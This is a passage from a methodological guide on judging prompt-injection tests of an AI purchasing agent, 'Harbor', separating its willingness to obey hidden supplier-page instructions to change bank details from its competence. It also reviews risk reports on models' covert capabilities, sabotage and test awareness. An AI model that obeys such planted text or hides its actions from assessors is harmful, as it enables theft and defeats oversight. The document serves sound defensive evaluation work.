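At 2% competence, 300 failed attacks provide about as much evidence as five on an agent that is 90% competent. At 0.1% competence, 300 failures provide almost none. If competence were below about 1.5 in 100,000, even 100,000 failed attacks would change the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur's boundary concerns harms that are rare because models seldom try to cause them, but it also applies when harms are rare because the agent usually fails when it tries.

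The rule of three gives the same limit in every row because it depends only on the number of attacks. At 2% competence, attacks succeed only 1% of the time even against the vulnerable system, so a limit of 1% can't distinguish it from the robust one.

Veterinarians make a similar calculation to show that a country is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, from the European Food Safety Authority, recommends testing 106 randomly chosen herds of cattle. It assumes that the disease, if present, would affect at least 3.5% of herds, and that the blood test detects 80% of infections. Each herd would then have a 0.035 × 0.80, or 2.8%, chance of testing positive, and all 106 would test negative only about 5% of the time. If the blood test detected only 2% of infections, reaching the same confidence would require testing about 4,300 herds. An outcome-only test of Harbor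 is like that less sensitive blood test, because when Harbor obeys an attacker, a theft results only 2% of the time.

#### How much evidence Harbor's zero carries

Harbor read the planted text in only 270 of its 300 runs, which reduces the evidence that it is robust to 3.5 bits, from the 3.9 bits in the table. The table's figure would change the odds by a factor of 15.

The 2% competence rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, and across that range the evidence from 270 failures varies from 0.4 bits, which barely changes the odds, to 12.5 bits, which changes them by a factor of nearly 6,000. The testers can't say how strong the evidence is without a better measurement of competence.

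#### The assumption that engagement and competence are independent

Multiplying an average h by an average c assumes that the agent is no more likely to start the tasks it can do than the ones it can't. Suppose Harbor can complete 4% of the thefts it starts on half of the 300 pages and none on the other half, for an average of 2%. If vulnerable and robust systems started thefts only on the pages where success was possible, with the same average engagement rates as before, the 300 failures would carry about 8 bits of evidence instead of 3.9. If both systems started thefts only on the other pages, the failures would carry no evidence.

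An agent may well avoid tasks it can't see how to do, in which case h will rise along with c after an upgrade. The calculation also assumes that the vulnerable and robust systems are equally likely to finish what they start, which is wrong if the robust one shows more late resistance. Testers can check for both problems by measuring engagement and completion separately for each kind of task, if they have enough runs of each.

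### Scoring engagement instead

Testers who score engagement remove c from the calculation. Each attack that the agent reads but doesn't act on then carries

log2(0.95 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.93 bits

in favor of the robust system, however incompetent the agent is. Each attack that it starts to carry out gives 3.3 bits in favor of the vulnerable one, because the vulnerable system would do this ten times as often.

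Harbor did not act on 150 of the 270 planted texts, which gives 139 bits of evidence against its being vulnerable. It acted on the other 120, which gives 399 bits of evidence that it is vulnerable. The net result is 260 bits in favor of vulnerability, whereas the completed thefts alone gave 3.5 bits against it.

Testers shouldn't add the two results together, because counting completed thefts is a less sensitive way of measuring engagement. Once they know that Harbor started 120 thefts, the probability that it finished none is (1 − c)^120 whether the system is vulnerable or robust. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the absence of completed thefts adds no evidence about which it is.

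The figure of 260 bits is far too precise, because the calculation allows only two values of h and treats the 270 pages as independent. But even if those pages carried only as much evidence as ten independent pages with the same proportion of engagement, the total would be nearly 10 bits, or odds of about 800 to one that Harbor is the vulnerable system.

Weak attacks provide little evidence even when engagement is scored. If the planted text is crude enough that a vulnerable system acts on it only 10% of the time and a robust one 5%, each ignored text provides only 0.08 bits of evidence that the system is robust. A judge that mistakes mentions of the attacker's text for engagement can also reduce the evidence, because its mistakes may narrow the gap between the two systems' measured engagement rates.

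### Failures with a common cause

All these calculations multiply the probabilities of separate attacks, which is valid only if the attacks are independent. Harbor's attacks may share a template, which would weaken the limit on the success rate. They may also all depend on the same missing skill, which would mainly affect the evidence about resistance.

#### Attacks built from the same template

If the testers made ten pages from one template by changing the supplier's name, the ten results will tend to agree. Statisticians describe the loss of information with a design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

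design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of attacks ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of attacks in each group, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, attacks in the same group are no more alike than attacks from different groups. If ρ is 1, all the attacks in a group have the same result, so each group counts as a single observation (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). In an example from *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021), surveyors visit 75 households in each village, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 15.8, so each village provides about as much information as five independently chosen households.

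The table shows the effect on Harbor's test if its 300 pages came from 30 templates with ten pages each.

| Correlation within a template (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number of attacks | Approximate limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.26 | 3.3 | 90 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.26 is realistic for language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

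Correlations can be much higher when one model repeats the same task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model. For the most consistent model, ten more ratings would have added the equivalent of less than 0.01 independent ratings. Running each of Harbor's pages ten more times might therefore add little evidence, and writing new kinds of pages could add much more.

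Kaur cautions that putting the effective sample size into the rule of three gives only a rough answer, and recommends a model in which the success rate varies between groups. Testers also can't estimate ρ from an all-zero record, because the results never vary. They can estimate it from Harbor's engagement labels, which do vary, or from a more competent agent's completed thefts on the same pages.

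The strength of the evidence also depends on what counts as one trial. According to Kaur, an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. When testing Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. But users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer because Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

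#### Attacks that need the same missing skill

Repeated failures at the same task often have a common cause. *The Retry Tax* (Wei-Jung Huang, 2026) analyzed a coding agent that tried each of 500 programming tasks four times. The agent completed 59.7% of the tasks when allowed one attempt and 70.0% when allowed four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 59.7% chance of success, the agent would have completed 97% of the tasks within four attempts. When it failed a task once, it usually failed that task again.

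*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined 159 attack prompts from HarmBench and found that the chance of a single attempt succeeding varied widely between prompts and was close to zero for many of them. Repeated attempts at one prompt behave like independent trials with that prompt's success rate, but a success rate pooled across prompts hides the ones that almost never work.

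For Harbor, the common cause may be that it can't edit supplier records, which would stop every theft in the test. The 1% limit on thefts by the present version would still be valid, because Harbor will lack the same skill at the purchasing desk. But the test can then provide almost no evidence about whether Harbor would resist the attacks.

To see how, imagine that the testers haven't yet made any open requests. They think it equally likely that Harbor can't edit a record at all (c = 0) and that it succeeds 60% of the time (c = 0.6). Someone who used the average competence of 30% and treated the attacks as independent would calculate that 300 failures carry 64 bits in favor of the robust system. But Harbor has the same competence in all 300 attacks, so the correct calculation averages over the two possibilities only once:

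P(n failures if vulnerable) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70^n

P(n failures if robust) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.97^n

| Failed attacks | Evidence for the robust system, attacks treated as independent | Evidence with the shared skill taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 100 | 21 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 300 | 64 bits | 0.0002 bits |

The evidence for robustness is strongest after nine failures and then weakens. A competent but vulnerable agent would rarely fail nine attacks in a row, while a competent and robust one often would, so nine failures slightly favor robustness. But even a robust agent with 60% competence would fail all 300 attacks only about once in 9,000 tests. After 300 failures, by far the most likely explanation is that Harbor can't do the task, in which case it would fail every time whether it was vulnerable or robust.

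In this situation, a few open requests will help, but more attacks of the same kind won't. An agent with 60% competence would fail five open requests in a row only 1% of the time. If Harbor succeeds at some of the five, the testers can rule out a lack of skill as the explanation, and the 300 failures become strong evidence of resistance, provided that the attacks were good enough to work on a vulnerable system. If it fails all five, the testers should treat the 300 failures as almost no evidence about resistance and score engagement instead.

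## Writing the conclusion, its limits and the conditions for testing again

The company now has to use Harbor's results to make a decision about the purchasing desk. A manager might write that Harbor is safe to use because it can't change a supplier's account number. This is an inability argument, one of the four kinds of safety argument that Clymer and colleagues described in 2024. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to the risk of an AI system manipulating the staff of the company that built it. In this version, the developer has to show that the model couldn't do the dangerous thing even if it tried and nothing else stopped it.

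### Direct and indirect arguments

Testers can make a direct inability argument by giving the model the whole dangerous task under realistic conditions and showing that it fails, or an indirect one by showing that it lacks a skill the task requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list three skills that a model might need to manipulate people: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and an understanding of what people believe and want. Scores below preset thresholds on tests of these skills would support the indirect argument.

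Direct arguments can require a lot of resources. As an example of an acceptable standard, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting this standard takes 4,603 independent trials per task even if the model never succeeds, and realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. Skill tests require far fewer resources, so the indirect argument is tempting.

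The indirect argument is weaker because it assumes that the listed skills cover every route to the harm. Harbor can rarely edit a supplier's record, but it also prepares orders, and it could add a note to one asking the accounts staff to update the supplier's number. Harbor's testers would miss this route if they argued that a theft requires editing the record. Strength in one skill can also make up for weakness in another. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of a model that understands people well but plans badly, which might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. They recommend relying on direct arguments where possible and setting the skill thresholds low enough to leave a buffer for any tools, better scaffold or further training that users may add after deployment.

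### What inability supports

Inability is a sound reason for calling a system safe in its present use. It can be a better reason than resistance, because testers don't have to know what the system would do if it were able to cause harm. A better-worded attack can also overcome resistance, as it did in CAISI's tests, but rewording alone won't help an attacker whose target can't do the task. An attacker can, however, include help in the planted text, such as step-by-step directions for the payments system. If thieves could plausibly write such directions, the testers should include them in the open requests too.

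In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, an outside evaluator, accepted an inability claim. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought a very expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 samples, might get the model to do hour-long software tasks reliably. It still accepted the conclusion because it judged that sabotage would require far more ability than that. With this margin, the conclusion could hold despite some measurement error.

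Anthropic cited the model's susceptibility to hidden instructions and jailbreaks as part of its evidence that the model had limited ability. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about how well the model handles complex tasks. Harbor's testers could make the same mistake with the 120 runs in which Harbor acted on the planted text. Those runs are evidence that Harbor resists planted instructions poorly, but they don't show whether it can edit a record.

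An inability argument does not support claims about how the system would behave if it gained the ability. If the ability is only weak, the argument may not support a claim about the present either. At a competence rate of 2%, for example, Harbor would carry out about eight thefts per 1,000 hostile pages.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The most important recent case concerns misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change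 to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to cause harm without leaving signs of it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the evidence that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at omitting things from their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Another claim is that severe misalignment across a broad range of situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic bases this partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its tests of the current ones.

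Those tests are much less informative if a model can hide what it is doing. As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false. The missing ability limits the harm that a misaligned model could do and is a reason to trust the tests for misalignment. If a later model gained strong covert capabilities, Anthropic would lose both its inability argument and much of its evidence of good behavior.

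Anthropic had used a similar argument before. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model was unable to undermine the company's alignment assessment, partly because of the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. When METR (2026) reviewed the report in March, its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment.

In August, Anthropic stated four limitations of its argument:

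- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.
- Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Harbor's testers have to admit versions of the first two, because better prompting might reveal more ability and the next model might be much more capable. Anthropic also limited its rating to the risk from the models it had at the time.

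METR published its own assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

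Anthropic and METR thus reached the same rating with different emphases, which affects how long the rating will hold. If the risk is low because the models are well aligned, a more capable model with similar training might also be safe, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough, the next model will need a new argument. The models' inability is also less certain than Harbor's. Harbor failed 98 of 100 open requests, whereas METR had been unable to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with its hardest software tasks.

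### When the tests of ability saturate

The August report also assesses the danger that AI systems will automate research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic's case in February had relied heavily on its survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests were already too easy. In May, METR (2026) published a review of that case, objecting to the size of the survey, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

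METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The rating was probably correct, but Anthropic hadn't shown that it was. Harbor's company could get lucky in the same way if it deployed Harbor on a bad argument and no thief attacked.

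By August, task-based tests had saturated and Anthropic was less confident. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, and that Anthropic thought its AI research was significantly faster as a result. But it didn't think AI had doubled the pace of progress, and a doubling was its threshold for concern.

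METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be reached before the risk becomes high.

A warning threshold helps only if people can tell when a system has crossed it, and in this case even evaluators with extensive access to private data couldn't be sure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't easily check the judgment. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant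 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Matching the statement to the evidence

Kaur ranks the claims a developer can make after a test with no harmful outputs. The number of prompts required depends on how often an unsafe model would cause harm. The figures below assume that a safer model would cause harm half as often.

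| Claim after a clean result | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the model is unsafe have halved | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An unsafe model would have passed less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A developer with too few prompts for any of these claims can still report an upper limit on the harm rate. Kaur writes that if none of AdvBench's 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the result supports a limit of one harmful output in 174. If an unsafe model would cause harm just once in 10,000 prompts, the developer should claim only the one-in-174 limit.

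An unsafe agent that lacks the ability to carry out an attack has a lower harm rate but is just as willing to obey attackers, which makes each of these claims harder to support. Kaur's ladder also doesn't separate claims about resistance from claims about ability, so Harbor's testers need a list that does.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | Can the company say it about Harbor? |
|---|---|---|
| No attack in this test succeeded | A working setup and an accurate check of the final state | Yes |
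| Attacks like these would rarely succeed against this version | Enough independent attacks to give an upper limit, and a description of how the testers chose them | Yes, with the limit stated |
| This version can rarely do the task | Open requests, serious elicitation and a threshold chosen in advance | Yes, for the prompts and tools the testers tried |
| This version is safe from this harm because it lacks the ability | A competence rate low enough to keep the harm tolerable, a margin, and a check of other routes to the same harm | No |
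| This version resists these attacks | Low engagement among runs that reached the attack, and a planted-fault model that the same attacks expose | No, because it engaged in 44% of those runs |
| A more capable version will be safe | Tests of that version, or safeguards that will block the harm whatever the agent does | No |

The company doesn't have to work through the statements in order. If an agent that was fully able to edit records read 270 attacks that work on vulnerable agents and acted on none of them, the result would support the claim of resistance. The company wouldn't need the claim about inability, which would be false.

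### A short reporting form

Kaur also gives a template with 22 entries that a developer should fill in for each type of harm before using a clean result in a safety argument. Most of the entries only require the developer to publish what it already knows. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret the rate of harmful outputs.

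Kaur designed the template for tests of harmful outputs in general, and it has no entries for the stage at which an attack stopped or for the system's competence. The shorter form below adds these, along with the cells of the coverage table that missing abilities blocked. It also adds that the Harbor test's 300 pages came from 30 templates, and that the engagement labels suggest a correlation of about 0.1 between pages from the same template.

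| Entry | Harbor's result |
|---|---|
| Harm | Hidden text on a supplier's page leads Harbor to change the supplier's bank account number |
| System | Exact model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, reasoning effort and time limit |
| Trial | One run on one page, with attacks written in advance |
| Thefts | 0 of 300 |
| 95% upper limit on the theft rate | 1% if the pages are independent, about 2% after allowing for shared templates |
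| Stage counts | 30 runs never reached the text, 150 reached it without acting on it, 120 started the theft, 0 completed it |
| Competence rate | 2 of 100 open requests (95% interval 0.24% to 7.0%) |
| Elicitation | One wording in the present scaffold, no fine-tuning |
| Planted fault | A copy trained to change account numbers started a theft on 18 of 20 pages, but scoring by outcome missed the fault |
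| Clean control | A version trained to ignore hidden text acted on 0 of 20 pages |
| Blocked cells | All 12 routes for this goal, because Harbor can rarely edit a record. It also can't open the PDFs on two of them |
| Strongest statement supported | Attacks like these would rarely succeed against this version, because it can rarely do the task |
| Re-test triggers | The changes that end the result, with the competence level that counts as a change |

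The entry on blocked cells is easy to misread. Across all ten attack goals, Harbor could have completed the attack in 50 cells, but none of those were for this goal. Every outcome in the category therefore reflects Harbor's lack of skill, and the testers' evidence about resistance to this attack comes almost entirely from the stage counts.

The two controls show whether engagement can distinguish a vulnerable agent from a robust one. The planted copy engaged on 90% of its pages and the clean version on none, but with only 20 pages, the clean version's true rate could be as high as 14%. Kaur recommends reporting such an upper limit when the true rate is uncertain, because it gives a cautious estimate of how much the test can show. The comparison would also be too favorable if the real system recognized the test and behaved better than it would in use.

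### Re-test triggers

A re-test trigger is a stated change in the system or its surroundings after which an old result no longer counts. The company should choose its triggers before it uses the result, because it will be under pressure to keep using Harbor once the purchasing staff depend on it.

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or further fine-tuning | Both ability and resistance may have changed | All attacks and open requests |
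| A new tool, permission or plug-in | Blocked cells may have opened | Open requests that use it, and every attack in the opened cells |
| Higher reasoning effort, a longer time limit or a new scaffold | The same model may finish more of what it starts | Open requests, and enough attacks to measure engagement |
| A competence rate above a set level | The attacks may no longer fail for lack of skill | All attacks that need the ability |
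| A new source of text that outsiders can write | Attackers have another route | Attacks on the new route |
| A new kind of attack, in research or in a real incident | The old attacks may have been too weak | New attacks, even if Harbor hasn't changed |

Reasoning effort is on the list because raising it can let the same model complete more harmful tasks, as it did in Sun and Zhang's test with a robot arm. A company that recorded only the model's name would miss a change in reasoning effort.

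The company also needs a rule about who may alter the triggers. Anthropic revised the wording of two of its capability thresholds in the August report, and thezvi argues that changing such rules should be much harder, especially when an event is about to test them. A company in a hurry to release a product can easily persuade itself that a particular crossing shouldn't count. But thezvi acknowledges that if nobody can relax a rule, companies have a reason to write weak ones. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the rates a test should be able to detect and the decision criteria before any decision about deployment. Harbor's company could do this and require a written reason, signed by someone outside the purchasing department, for any later change.

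### Setting the margin

To choose the competence level that triggers a new test, the company starts from the harm it will tolerate. Suppose it accepts at most four thefts per 1,000 hostile pages. Harbor starts the theft on 40% of all attack pages, so the highest tolerable competence rate is

0.004 ÷ 0.40 = 0.01, or 1%

This figure includes no margin for improvement between tests. Improving only the scaffold, the software around the model, more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance on one research test, so the company allows a factor of two for such changes.

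It allows another factor of two for small gains in skill, because these compound over a long task. If changing an account number takes ten actions and Harbor can't recover from a mistake, a competence rate of 2% means it gets each action right about 68% of the time. Raising that to 73%, which someone watching Harbor work might not notice, would more than double the competence rate, to 4.3%.

With a total factor of four, the company can rely on inability only if Harbor's competence rate is below 0.25%, even after allowing for measurement error. To be 95% confident of that, the testers would need 1,197 open requests without a single success. Harbor succeeded on two of its first 100, so it fails this standard. Its measured rate of 2% is above even the 1% limit that makes no allowance for improvement.

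The calculation also assumes that engagement stays at 40%. The testers tried two stronger models in Harbor's scaffold, and the worse one had an engagement rate of 60%. At that rate, the highest tolerable competence rate would fall from 1% to about 0.7%. A cautious company could assume that Harbor starts every theft, which would lower the limit to 0.4%.

A margin like this protects only against gradual improvement. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that abilities can appear suddenly in larger models, and a jump from 2% to 60% would exceed any factor the company is likely to choose. The company should therefore run a full test on each new model, even if the last competence rate was far below the limit.

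Since Harbor can't meet the standard for inability, the company decides that a person must confirm every change of bank details, using contact information that Harbor can't edit. The company still wants to know when Harbor's skill improves, because a more capable Harbor would send the staff many more false requests to catch. The testers repeat the 100 open requests every month and run the attacks again if Harbor completes seven or more. If Harbor's true completion rate is still 2%, about 0.4% of the monthly checks will reach that threshold by chance. If the rate has risen to 10%, each check has an 88% chance of detecting the change.

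### Two conclusions for Harbor

A bad conclusion can use only correct numbers:

> Harbor withstood all 300 attempts to make it change a supplier's bank details. Our attacks covered 75% of the combinations of goal and route, and our test method detected 90% of planted faults. Harbor is secure against hidden instructions, and the next version will be even more capable.

The word "withstood" implies that Harbor resisted, although it started the theft in 120 runs. The 75% includes 40 cells in which Harbor lacked the ability to complete the attack. The 90% comes from faults that the developer planted in a stronger model. Using the same outcome-based scoring, the test detected only 10% of the faults planted in Harbor. The last sentence presents greater capability as good news, but it is the change most likely to make the attacks succeed.

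A better conclusion is longer, mainly because it explains why the attacks failed:

> Harbor changed no account numbers in 300 attacks. We are 95% confident that the present version's theft rate on pages like these is below about 2%. The attacks failed mainly because Harbor can rarely edit a supplier's record. It read the hidden instruction in 270 runs and started to carry it out in 120 of them (44%). When a manager openly asked it to make the same change, it succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts. We therefore do not claim that Harbor resists this attack. At these rates, about eight hostile pages in 1,000 would lead to a theft, twice the number we accept. If a later version completed 60% of open requests, we would expect thefts on 9% to 36% of such pages, depending mostly on how often it obeyed the hidden text. Better attacks could raise the rate. We have not tested resistance to instructions in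 PDFs or to requests to delete a supplier. Harbor may prepare changes to bank details only if a person confirms each one. These results no longer apply if anyone changes Harbor's model, tools, permissions, scaffold, time limit or reasoning effort, or if it completes seven or more of the 100 monthly requests.

Many people will read only the first line or a summary slide, so both have to include the reason the attack failed. The company could write, "Harbor tried to change the account number in 44% of the runs where it read the attack, and failed because it can rarely edit a record."
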